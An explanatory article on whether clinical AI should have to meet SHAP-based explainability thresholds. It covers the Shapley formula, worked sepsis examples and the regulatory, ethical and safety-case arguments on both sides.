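# Explainability thresholds for high-stakes clinical AI: SHAP cut-offs, what they measure and what they prove after harm

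## What SHAP values are and what a threshold on them could mean

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and gives a prediction or recommendation about a patient's care. Much of it uses data from hospital records, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and earlier admissions. These models take one row of values per patient and return a risk, such as the chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next day. Each input is called a feature. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides a single prediction among its features, assigning part of the risk to the lactate result, for example, and part to age.

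Some people want hospitals to use clinical AI in high-stakes decisions only if its output comes with an explanation that meets a measurable standard. A minimum score computed from SHAP values is a natural candidate because SHAP already produces numbers, but "a SHAP threshold" could mean at least four different things. Clinical papers also use many other thresholds that are unrelated to the quality of an explanation.

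### A sepsis score with SHAP on the screen

When a doctor in the United States suspects sepsis in an adult and orders a blood culture, the hospital can also run the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a program from the company Prenosis. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024), a copy of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review file, describes how it works. The program passes up to 22 features from the patient's record through 1,000 decision trees, averages and recalibrates the results, and shows a score from 0 to 100 with a category of low, medium, high or very high. Below the score, it uses SHAP values to list the readings that raised this patient's score and those that lowered it. On the sample screen, for a patient with a score of 92, the readings that raised the score include a respiratory rate of 63 breaths a minute and a systolic blood pressure of 77, and those that lowered it include the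 platelet count and creatinine level. According to the same file, a clinically abnormal reading can still have a small SHAP value because other features contributed more.

In the order authorising the device, the FDA (2024) noted that too high a category can lead to unnecessary treatment and too low a category can lead to delayed or ineffective treatment. Staff may also misread the program's output or rely on it too much. In the validation study, physicians who reviewed the charts found sepsis in seven of the 232 patients whom the program had put in the low category. "High-stakes" refers to decisions like these, in which a wrong output can contribute to death or lasting injury before anyone has time to correct it.

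Other tools in this area also use SHAP. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes a sepsis model that ran every hour inside a hospital's electronic record system and sent alerts to clinicians. Its developers used SHAP to see whether each feature had raised or lowered a prediction. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) uses a web calculator for *E. coli* infection in intensive care as its worked example. The calculator includes SHAP charts with its individual risk estimates.

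A model from Southampton, England, is a useful contrast because staff usually have days to notice a mistake. Duckworth, Burns and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, trained it to predict at admission what care a patient will need after leaving hospital. They suggest that staff use the SHAP values to find the part of the record worth rechecking when a prediction looks odd. A mistake can still do real harm by leaving someone in a hospital bed too long. When the paper came out, the team had yet to build the model into a system for clinicians.

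### Readable models and explanations after the fact

A model is interpretable, roughly, if a person can follow how it reaches its output, as with a single decision tree. A model that combines a thousand trees is too complex to follow, so it needs a post hoc explanation.

An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can read. For example, a points score might give two points for high lactate and one for low blood pressure, and the nurse calls a doctor if the total reaches three. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts logistic regression, single decision trees and rule lists in this group and compares them with the scoring systems that clinicians already use. A post hoc explanation is an account of a prediction that a separate method computes afterwards. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017),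 which introduced SHAP, states that a simple model is its own best explanation. For a complex model it proposes a second, simpler "explanation model" that approximates the first, and everything SHAP displays comes from this second model.

The *E. coli* calculator shows how easily the two are confused. Its developers chose its features partly with LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors and leaves a short list that a person can read. But the final model was a support vector machine, whose arithmetic does not reduce to a list. Zhang and colleagues point out that interpreting it required SHAP.

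A reader can follow a model's calculation perfectly and still learn something false about the patients. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then made that dependence increasingly nonlinear. As they did, a linear model, the standard example of a readable model, began to put weight on features that had no part in the outcome. Being able to read a model therefore shows what it computes but not whether that is true of the disease, and the same holds for SHAP.

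### From dividing winnings to dividing a risk

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for splitting a gain among players who produced it together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953, and it became a central idea in the theory of cooperative games (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines it in the form that is easiest to calculate. The players arrive in a random order, with every order equally likely, and each player's value is the amount that player adds to the gain on arrival, averaged over all the orders.

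One of Shapley's examples concerns gloves. A matched pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove for nothing. Suppose two people hold a right glove each and a third holds the only left glove. The three can arrive in six orders. The holder of the left glove completes a pair in the four orders where someone else arrives first, so that person's value is 4/6 of a dollar, about 67 cents. Each holder of a right glove completes a pair in one order out of six, so each has a value of about 17 cents. The three values add up to the dollar. Shapley had proved that no other division meets these conditions: interchangeable players get equal amounts, the amounts use up the whole gain, and the values for two games added together are the sums of the separate values.

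To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the players and the model's output as the money. Lundberg and Lee cite three earlier methods that did this. They proved that six existing explanation methods share the same form, a base number plus one number per feature, and that within this form only the Shapley rule has three properties together. The base number and the feature numbers add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number does not fall when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more, whichever other features are present.

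In symbols, let there be *n* features, let S be any set of them that leaves out feature *i*, and let v(S) be the output one would expect from the model if only the features in S were known. The SHAP value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and *i*) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every such set S and |S| is the number of features in it. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The formula is Shapley's average over orders of arrival, with the orders that give the same answer collected together.

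A second equation follows, and it matters a good deal later:

prediction − base value = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The base value is the starting prediction, usually the model's average over a set of reference patients. The ImmunoScore uses the mean score in its training data. The base value and the SHAP values always add up to the model's prediction, however good or bad the model is. When features are added in any one order, the changes in the prediction add up to the difference between the base value and the final prediction, and averaging over orders keeps that total the same. A requirement that SHAP values "account for the whole prediction" would therefore check only the arithmetic.

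Most models cannot run with a feature missing. To treat a feature as unknown, SHAP replaces its value with values from a set of reference patients, runs the model on each, and averages the results. The SHAP values for a given prediction therefore depend on which reference patients are chosen.

The amount of computation limited SHAP's use at first. Twenty-two features make more than four million possible sets, and the number doubles with each further feature. The ImmunoScore estimates its SHAP values from 100 rounds of random sampling instead of working through every set. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found an exact method, TreeExplainer, that takes far less time. They estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to calculate the basic SHAP values for one kidney-disease dataset, and more than three years to calculate the finer values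 that separate out the effects of pairs of features. They also found that boosted trees, which add up many small trees trained one after another, predicted better than both linear models and neural networks on all three of their medical datasets. TreeExplainer made SHAP fast and exact for models that do well on tables, the form most hospital records take.

That largely explains why SHAP is now so common. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a scoping review, found 22 studies that used an explanation method, and 21 of them used SHAP. Padmanabhan and colleagues report that many people regard it as the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions.

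### A model with two inputs

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts whether a patient on the ward will deteriorate. It has two yes-or-no features, high lactate (L) and low blood pressure (B). High lactate in the blood is a common sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The model has only four possible outputs:

| High lactate | Low blood pressure | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | f(0,0) = 0.05 |
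| yes | no | f(1,0) = 0.25 |
| no | yes | f(0,1) = 0.15 |
| yes | yes | f(1,1) = 0.65 |

Nobody would need SHAP for this model, because readers can understand it directly. That makes it a useful example, since anyone can compare the explanation with the whole calculation.

For a patient with both signs, compared with a reference patient who has neither, the base value is 0.05 and the prediction is 0.65. SHAP values divide the difference of 0.60 between the two signs, which can be added in either order.

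| Order of joining | Lactate adds | Low pressure adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| lactate, then pressure | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| pressure, then lactate | 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.60 |
| average (SHAP value) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Lactate gets 0.35 and low blood pressure gets 0.25. The averaging matters here because lactate adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes last. An older shortcut for explaining trees used only the order in which the tree tested the features. Lundberg and colleagues showed that it gave too little credit to features near the top of the tree, as in the first row of the table, where lactate comes first and gets only 0.20.

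The two signs together also raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Lactate alone raises it by 0.20 and low pressure alone by 0.10, a total of 0.30, but both together raise it by 0.60. The extra 0.30 appears only when both signs are present, and the Shapley rule splits it evenly between them. Lactate's 0.35 is therefore 0.20 from lactate alone plus 0.15 from the combination. TreeExplainer can report these two parts separately, but a display with one bar per feature shows only their total.

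For a patient with high lactate and normal pressure, the model predicts 0.25, and the SHAP values are 0.20 for lactate and zero for pressure. Lactate's SHAP value has fallen from 0.35 to 0.20, although the laboratory finding and the model are the same as before. A SHAP value describes a feature's contribution to one patient's prediction, and it depends on that patient's other features.

### Four things a threshold could grade

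Most simply, a SHAP threshold could be a minimum size, so that at least one feature must have a SHAP value of, say, 0.30 or more before staff may use the output. The reason would be that a clinician can check a prediction that depends mainly on one feature. Under this rule, the patient with both signs passes because lactate has a value of 0.35, but the patient with high lactate alone fails at 0.20, even though lactate accounts for the whole difference between that patient's prediction and the reference patient's. Published values can fall close to such a threshold. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, an intensive-care patient with a predicted mortality of 0.84 had a SHAP value of +0.31 for the ratio of two blood proteins, CRP and albumin. The minimum also needs a unit because, as Padmanabhan and colleagues note, software may display SHAP values as probabilities or as log-odds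 (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). On the log-odds scale, the patient with both signs has values of about 2.10 for lactate and 1.46 for pressure, and a minimum of 0.30 would exclude very little.

A rule could instead set a minimum share, requiring the top few features to account for most of the total. This more or less removes the unit. Lactate accounts for 0.35 of 0.60, or 58 per cent, and would fail a rule requiring one feature to account for 60 per cent. But once some SHAP values are negative, the share can be taken of either the net change or the total movement in both directions. In a simple case from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10 per cent and the patient's is 15. The difference consists of +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications. Blood pressure accounts for 80 per cent of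 the net change of 5 points, but 57 per cent of the 7 points of movement in both directions. Duckworth and colleagues count movement in both directions when they report the relative importance of features, but they use it to rank features across many patients and set no threshold.

Both of these numbers describe how the risk is spread over the features, not how good the explanation is. A patient who is ill in six ways at once will have a flat spread even with the best possible explanation. Judging the explanation itself requires an explanation-quality score, and most proposals use one of two properties. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model computes. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input or the method's settings change slightly.

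A stability threshold of this sort already exists in a regulatory file. Innolitics lists a test of the reproducibility of SHAP values among the tests of the ImmunoScore. It used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when repeated measurements of the same patients agree. The ten leading features had to score above 0.90 and the others above 0.75, with none below 0.50. All of them did except temperature, which scored between 0.50 and 0.75, and the summary records the test as met. Because the coefficient describes a whole group of patients, it can support a decision to put a device on the market, but it cannot be used to withhold an individual patient's score, as a cut-off on each output would have to be.

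Similarly, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers repeat the SHAP analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and fail the model if its most influential features change rank substantially or switch direction. They do not say how much change is substantial. Lundberg and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on 21 performance measures to compare the methods with one another. A high rank in that comparison does not show that a method is good enough to use for a patient.

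The last meaning, a display limit, is the most common in practice. Charts have limited room, so software hides features below some limit. In the review of lifestyle studies, the charts showed between 6 and 50 features, most often 20. A display limit changes what the clinician sees, though it doesn't accept or reject anything. With a limit of 0.30, the chart for the patient with both signs would show only lactate, which accounts for 0.35 of the 0.60 rise. Developers sometimes go further and drop the low-scoring features from the model. This produces a different model with different predictions, and the old SHAP values no longer apply to it.

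### Alert thresholds and clinical cut-offs

Hospitals already use thresholds on the risk score, which are easy to confuse with the SHAP thresholds above. The ImmunoScore changes category at 12.2, 30.6 and 87.2. Its developers set the lowest cut-off to catch as many sepsis cases as possible while accepting false alarms in half of the patients without sepsis, the middle one to balance missed cases against false alarms, and the highest to pick out the top 5 per cent of predicted risk. None of these cut-offs uses SHAP values. If the hospital with the two-feature model sets its alert at a risk of 0.50, only patients with both signs trigger it, whether or not anyone computes a SHAP value. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting New-onset acute organ injury*, on patients with an infection of the bile ducts, treats risk thresholds and SHAP values separately, as is usual. It tested alert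 thresholds on the predicted risk from 0.01 to 0.80 to see where the model would do more good than harm, and separately ranked the features by average SHAP size.

The other source of confusion is the clinical cut-off that researchers read off a SHAP chart. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning–Based Models to Predict In-Hospital Mortality*, a study of dangerous heart rhythms, uses a dependence plot, which shows a feature's measured value against its SHAP value across many patients. In the plot for lactate, the SHAP value changes from negative to positive at some point, which researchers may mistakenly report as the level at which lactate becomes dangerous.

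The point where a feature's SHAP value changes sign need not be the point where the feature becomes dangerous, as Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model with independent features shows. In that formula, the SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average in the reference data. Suppose each unit of lactate adds 0.05 to the predicted risk and the reference patients average 2 units. A patient at 4 gets +0.10, a patient at 1 gets −0.05, and the sign changes at exactly 2, the reference average. It would still change at 2 if lactate became dangerous at 3 or at 6. In a model with nonlinear effects or interactions, the sign can change elsewhere, but a SHAP value of zero still means only that the feature neither raises nor lowers the prediction relative to the reference patients.

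Clinicians who ask for thresholds on these displays often want one of these two things. Some of the cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* asked for lines on the SHAP chart showing normal ranges, which are limits on the measurement. One clinician in the same study said they did not know what a SHAP value was. *Machine Learning in Myasthenia Gravis*, a review of models for a disease that weakens the muscles, faults a SHAP analysis for defining no conditions that would trigger action, and recommends that designers set "trigger points". A trigger point could be a threshold on the risk, a measurement or the SHAP value, and the review does not specify which. There is little evidence to help designers choose. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis models, 64 studies reported an explanation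 method, most often SHAP, but few connected its output to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or a clinician's later actions.

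## The case for requiring explanations that meet a measurable standard

A clinician who sees a risk score has to decide whether to act on it, and if the patient comes to harm, someone has to find out why and tell the family. People who want explanations to be compulsory argue that nobody can do these things properly with the score alone. Their arguments from clinical responsibility, openness after harm and hidden errors all support requiring an explanation. Only the argument from inspection supports measuring the explanation, and far fewer authors make it.

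### Grounds for accepting or rejecting advice

Clinicians remain responsible for decisions that software has contributed to, so they need grounds for accepting or rejecting its advice in each case. A score of 92 out of 100 does not provide those grounds, so whoever displays the score must also supply them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) sets out both sides of the debate for intensive care and asks how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they do not fully understand. The *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, warns that when a decision is life-critical and the tool's logic is obscure, the result can be either "decision paralysis" or misplaced trust.

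Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) gave an early and fairly full statement of the argument in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They start from a disagreement between doctor and software. A doctor who can see which factors produced the recommendation can check whether they make clinical sense, whether the mistake is the doctor's or the software's. In the two-input model, for example, the patient with both signs has a risk of 0.65, which sets off the alert at 0.50. SHAP attributes part of that risk to low blood pressure, which a doctor has reason to discount if they know that this patient's pressure has been low for years without harm. With normal pressure, the model would give 0.25, well below the alert threshold.

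This is a systematic error, one that recurs because the training data did not represent some group of patients. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mostly with such errors. Random errors are much harder to spot, and nobody checks a wrong answer from the tool if it matches the doctor's.

Amann and colleagues also compare AI with a blood test. A laboratory understands the chemistry of the test but cannot explain why one patient's result came out as it did. They call understanding how a system works in general first-level explainability, and explaining an individual result second-level explainability. SHAP can offer the second, which ordinary diagnostic tests cannot, and they think riskier uses will regularly need it. Because methods now exist that reveal at least the main features behind a prediction, they object on moral grounds to developers leaving them out, which deprives doctors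 of a way to catch misclassified patients. They would accept performance alone only where no explanation is possible.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) argues against the common view that a good track record is enough to justify relying on a model, because what happens to the patient depends on the final decision, which a person usually makes. In one experiment it cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They scored 55.5 per cent without the advice and 53.9 per cent with it, because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those given a system with 85 per cent accuracy did worse than those given one with 75 per cent, and spent less time and effort on the task. None of the participants were clinicians, but the results show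 that a more accurate model does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

They don't show that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman concedes that displays of feature importance, such as SHAP's, have brought little or no improvement in experiments, although a few explanations designed to make the advice easier to check did reduce over-reliance. He blames the methods, because people who saw the displays could not predict the model's output any better, which he takes to mean that they had not understood the model. His argument supports explanation in general but counts against SHAP.

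Buijsman argues that someone must be able to explain the final decision, but he does not want a strict rule either. He thinks the decision can be explained even with an opaque model, if the model is used for the right task. In one of his examples, a sepsis system suggests which tests to order. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the results and can explain it without mentioning the system.

### An account for the harmed patient

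Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, base their argument on an invented case. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department lethargic, unwell and mildly confused, with borderline vital signs. An AI triage tool rates her as low risk for sepsis, so senior doctors see other patients first. Several hours later she goes into septic shock. She was taking a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, and the tool relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. The investigators cannot determine why the tool gave her confusion little weight, and the vendor declines to disclose how the model weighs its inputs.

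British law places a duty of candour on healthcare providers. After a safety incident, they must tell the patient what happened, as far as the facts are known, and apologise. Ibrahim and Hudson base their argument on this duty.

1. After serious harm, the provider owes the patient a truthful account and, where possible, a meaningful explanation.
2. If an AI output shaped the patient's care, the explanation has to cover how that output came about.
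3. The design of some systems prevents anyone from giving this part of the explanation.
4. A hospital that uses such a system for high-risk care can foresee that it will fail in its duty, so there is a presumption against using it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Ibrahim and Hudson accept that medicine is full of uncertainty and that candour does not require complete knowledge. A doctor may not know why a patient deteriorated, but others can still question the doctor and examine the reasoning. Ibrahim and Hudson object to "structural opacity", where the design of the system rules out such questioning. Amann and colleagues had raised a similar worry about consent. They argued that a patient who learns afterwards that advice came from an opaque system may fairly ask for an explanation that the doctor cannot give.

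The invented case supports the third premise less well than it appears to, because part of the investigators' trouble is that the vendor will not share information. They would have been just as stuck with a simple points score if the vendor had kept the points secret. Ibrahim and Hudson address this separately by proposing that vendors be legally required to supply the software needed for a retrospective audit.

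They also list what a meaningful explanation contains: the main clinical features behind the output, the logic of the inference in medical terms, and the model's known limits or error rates for patients like this one. SHAP values address only the first. On the triage screen, they might have shown that a normal heart rate was lowering the woman's score, and a doctor who knew about the beta-blocker could have acted on that. But someone would still have had to test the tool on patients who take beta-blockers to know how often it misses sepsis in them.

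Ibrahim and Hudson consider the objections that an opaque tool may save more lives and that doctors cannot always explain their decisions either. They reply that an investigator can at least question a doctor, and that better results on average do not release a hospital from answering to the patient it harmed. They admit that hospitals will have to trade performance against explanation but do not say how much performance hospitals should give up for an explanation.

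Ibrahim and Hudson's requirement therefore depends on the risk. A program that predicts missed appointments can be opaque. For moderate-risk tools, such as those that monitor chronic disease, it is enough to provide SHAP values or the output of LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions around one patient. High-risk systems in critical care, acute diagnosis or emergency triage need robust explanations, reasoning that clinicians can follow, and case-level audit, which lets investigators review what the system did for one patient. A sepsis tool that offered only a SHAP chart would not meet this standard. Ibrahim and Hudson warn that SHAP and LIME can be unstable, unfaithful to the model or open to manipulation.

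### Errors that a ranking can expose

A model can do well in testing by relying on something that has little to do with the illness, and the test results won't show this if the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients. A clinician might catch the problem by looking at a list of the model's inputs ranked by importance and noticing one that doesn't belong. Developers should therefore have to produce such a list before anyone uses the model on patients.

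Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many items in the hospital record, not selected beforehand. A visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Priests visit the dying, so the association is real, but if the pattern of visits changed, the model could give the wrong risk for patients who were just as ill as before. Amann and colleagues describe a model that was very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-rays at Mount Sinai hospital but performed far worse elsewhere. It had been detecting the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used only for high-risk patients in intensive care.

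The priest example supports SHAP better than the X-ray machine example does. A priest's visit is a named item in the record, so it would appear by name in a ranking, and most doctors would question it. An X-ray machine leaves only traces in the pixels, so a ranking would not name it. Abgrall and colleagues report that researchers who studied models for detecting COVID-19 on chest images needed other tools, including maps that highlight the influential parts of an image. With these tools, they found that some models relied on marks such as the letter "R" beside the patient's right side. The Mount Sinai fault was also discovered through use at other hospitals, which is a test of performance. Amann and colleagues claim that an explanation method would have exposed it sooner, before anyone spent time and money on clinical validation.

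### Explanations in the NHS safety file

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) sets out a procedure for finding errors. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for the makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it, already require safety documents. The Hazard Log records each known hazard and its controls, and the Clinical Safety Case presents the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. Both standards were written when health software could be relied on to give the same output for the same input, and neither defines what evidence an AI product should provide about its reasoning. Gigiu's Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework has five checkpoints, each of which adds a type of explanation to an existing safety document, so no new documents are needed.

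| Checkpoint | Evidence from explanations | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | SHAP summaries and feature rankings for the whole model; checks for bias | Hazard Log |
| Validation and verification | SHAP or LIME explanations of single cases, set against clinical expectations | Clinical Risk Management File |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' reviews of whether they can use the displays | Clinical Evaluation Report |
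| Risk control and safety justification | A summary that links the model's behaviour to the safety arguments | Clinical Safety Case |
| Surveillance after release | Repeated checks for changes in the explanations | Surveillance plan and reports |

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. SHAP values across many patients show that the model puts too much weight on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and respiratory rate, so it may miss patients with atypical sepsis. The safety team records this as a new hazard and analyses how the failure could happen and what harm it could do. The developers add training data and retrain the model. A second SHAP analysis shows a better balance, and LIME explanations of single predictions fit the expected physiology. These results go into the Clinical Safety Case. After release, regular audits check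 whether the feature rankings have drifted.

The example shows where the documentation would fit, but not whether the procedure makes patients safer, because Gigiu invented the system and its results and says the framework has not yet been tested in a live NHS setting. Gigiu also treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" evidence, to be read alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. Gigiu would apply the framework first to lower-risk applications and counts triage tools among them, whereas Ibrahim and Hudson put emergency triage in their highest tier.

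The simulated safety team also had to decide that the model gave lactate too little weight. The framework has no rule for that decision, so two safety officers could reach opposite decisions from the same SHAP chart. Gigiu recommends that developers report how stable their explanations are and set thresholds for drift, but suggests no value for either.

### Why ask for a measure

A duty to explain protects patients only if someone other than the vendor can check that the vendor has met it. If the duty is to give a "meaningful" or "sufficient" explanation, the result depends on who checks. An inspector therefore needs a defined measurement and a level that counts as failure. Abgrall and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret a high-risk system's output, but sets no specific level of explainability.

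*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers have agreed on measures for a model's predictions, such as how well it separates patients who fall ill from those who don't, but not for its explanations. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) similarly object that reporting standards for medical AI list what developers must disclose but set no numerical threshold that a system must meet. They prefer a pass-or-fail verdict to a sliding score, because a score can obscure whether a system has met the threshold. In support, they cite an audit that published figures on bias in named commercial AI products, after which the vendors made corrections. The audit is evidence for publishing measurements of bias, but it doesn't show whether vendors would respond in the same way to a poor explanation score.

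*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts the risks of clinical AI into near-term, transitional and longer-term, and places opacity in all three. For unequal performance between groups of patients, it calls for thresholds set in advance, such as a minimum performance for each group and a maximum difference between groups, with remedies up to suspending the system. But for explanations it asks only for "minimum expectations" in proportion to clinical risk. These include telling users about the AI, documenting decisions it supported and, where the stakes are high, justifying why the clinician followed or overrode it. An auditor could confirm that the justification is in the notes but would have no standard for judging the explanation behind it.

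The difference arises because an auditor can compare predictions for a group of patients with what happened to them, but has no record of what the correct explanation would have been. Yang and colleagues present their framework as a viewpoint that still needs validation, and they worry that such requirements will burden small developers and community hospitals most.

### Who goes as far as a number

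Most proposals for requiring explanations do not set a measurable standard. Amann and colleagues want explanations as a general requirement and call for a framework to define the "right" level. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) proposed minimal criteria to serve the needs of doctors and others with a stake in healthcare. Yang and colleagues and Ibrahim and Hudson make the requirement stricter as clinical risk rises. Ibrahim and Hudson state that they have not tried to set thresholds for SHAP or LIME.

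Other authors want to grade the explanation itself. The anaesthesiology review names four properties to measure:

- **Fidelity**, or faithfulness: train a second model on only the features that SHAP selects and see how closely its predictions match the full model's on new data.
- **Stability:** change the inputs slightly, many times over, and see whether the features keep their order.
- **Comprehensibility:** test the explanations on anaesthetists, with standard questionnaires on usability and mental effort.
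- **Clinical alignment:** ask experts whether the explanations fit what medicine knows about the disease.

The review leaves future studies to determine the acceptable level of fidelity. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) combines fidelity and robustness into one score for SHAP and LIME explanations. A score of 0 means the explanation should not be trusted, and a score of 1 means it is perfect for the task. An explanation that scores in between may or may not be appropriate, so there is no cut-off in the range where one would be most useful.

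Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a set of tests that a model must pass before a hospital deploys it, including one with a numerical threshold based on SHAP. The test first identifies the three features with the largest average absolute SHAP values across all patients. It then counts the patients whose own largest SHAP value belongs to one of those three features. The model passes if they make up at least 80% of all patients. The idea is that clinicians will find a model easier to interpret if the features they associate with high risk also drive most individual scores.

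Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge the test's limits. It measures whether the SHAP values agree with one another, not whether they are faithful to the model. The 0.80 threshold is a default that users can change, and nobody has calibrated it against clinical results. Their table of reasons for the default thresholds covers the speed test in the same category but not the 0.80. The two-input model would score 1.00 whatever its predictions, because both of its features are always in the top three. In a larger model, a patient who is at risk for an unusual reason lowers the score even when the explanation is correct.

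The 0.80 threshold applies to the model as a whole, like the limits in the ImmunoScore's reproducibility test, so it cannot be used to withhold an individual patient's score. None of these papers proposes a minimum SHAP value that each output must reach before a clinician may use it.

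## The case for tested performance or readable models instead

Some authors share the worry about hidden errors but think an explanation computed afterwards is the wrong remedy. One group asks for evidence that the system works on patients, whether or not anyone can explain it. Another wants developers to build models that people can read without SHAP. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

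### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Blackman and Veerapen name the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first. London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Another paper in the review adds paracetamol, metformin and gastric bypass surgery. Doctors use all of these because experience and trials showed that they help.

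London argues that in medicine, where causes are often unknown, a plausible theory is weaker evidence than a careful test. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory held that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials later showed that the theory was false. Explaining a model's output shows only which associations the model has learned, not what causes them. London concludes that a hospital that gives up accuracy for explainability will miss diagnoses and order needless tests for an unproven benefit. Doctors' own judgement is often no easier to explain. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to state the associations behind the decision.

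Blackman and Veerapen present two rebuttals to the comparison with drugs. The first is that drug trial results often hold in other hospitals, whereas a model's accuracy can collapse in another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during its development, but in a hospital in Thailand poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. This is a good reason to retest a model wherever it is used, but a weaker reason to require explanations, which would not have made those images gradable.

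The second rebuttal concerns individual decisions. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors went into that choice, and might decide against it for a patient whose age or ethnicity the trials hardly covered. The doctor cannot see the factors behind an opaque model's output. This difference is real, but the doctor prescribing lithium relies partly on knowing who took part in the trials, and a vendor could supply the same information about the patients used to train and test an opaque model.

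Blackman and Veerapen are persuaded by the case against opaque systems that act on their own, but they do not extend it to all opaque tools. They object that many who argue for explainability treat a decision made by a doctor who consulted an unexplained output as though the software had made it alone.

### The cost of demanding both

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) advises against requiring explanations, even alongside good test results. It describes ways current explanation methods fail and can cause problems in decisions about individual patients. People want explanations largely for trust and transparency, and Ghassemi and colleagues consider rigorous testing, on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, a more direct route to both.

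*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes how an explanation could leave a doctor worse off than having none. A post hoc method only approximates the original model, so doctors receive reasons that sound right but may not be the ones that produced the output, and they fit those reasons into what they already believe. The paper calls the result "ersatz understanding". How serious this problem is for SHAP depends on its technical faults, but any display that looks more informative than it is risks creating false confidence.

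They also expect a strict rule to change which models reach patients. If regulators approve only models that a simple explanation can match closely, as a cut-off on faithfulness would require, developers will avoid highly nonlinear models, which are the hardest to match and may be the most accurate for images and genetic data.

Babic and colleagues want well-designed clinical trials instead, at least for some higher-risk devices. They compare AI with a prescription drug that a doctor trusts because the FDA and other experts have examined it, even if the doctor knows nothing about the trial. But most AI devices had not had to meet that standard. Babic and colleagues report that most had reached the American market by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial.

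They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what happens. A doctor who doubts the low blood pressure in the two-input model could switch it to normal and see the new risk at once, without any Shapley values.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a reply to such criticisms in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even an approximate explanation can improve users' practical understanding of a model, help them justify their decisions and make clinicians and AI more accurate together. Experiments can settle the last claim.

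### Reasons owed to the public

There is also a political argument for explanations that does not depend on whether they improve care. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure holds that people are owed reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, and that opaque AI cannot supply them. This standard comes from John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires those who exercise public power to justify it in terms citizens can reasonably accept. Maclure proposes an explicability threshold that any AI should have to meet to be available for such decisions.

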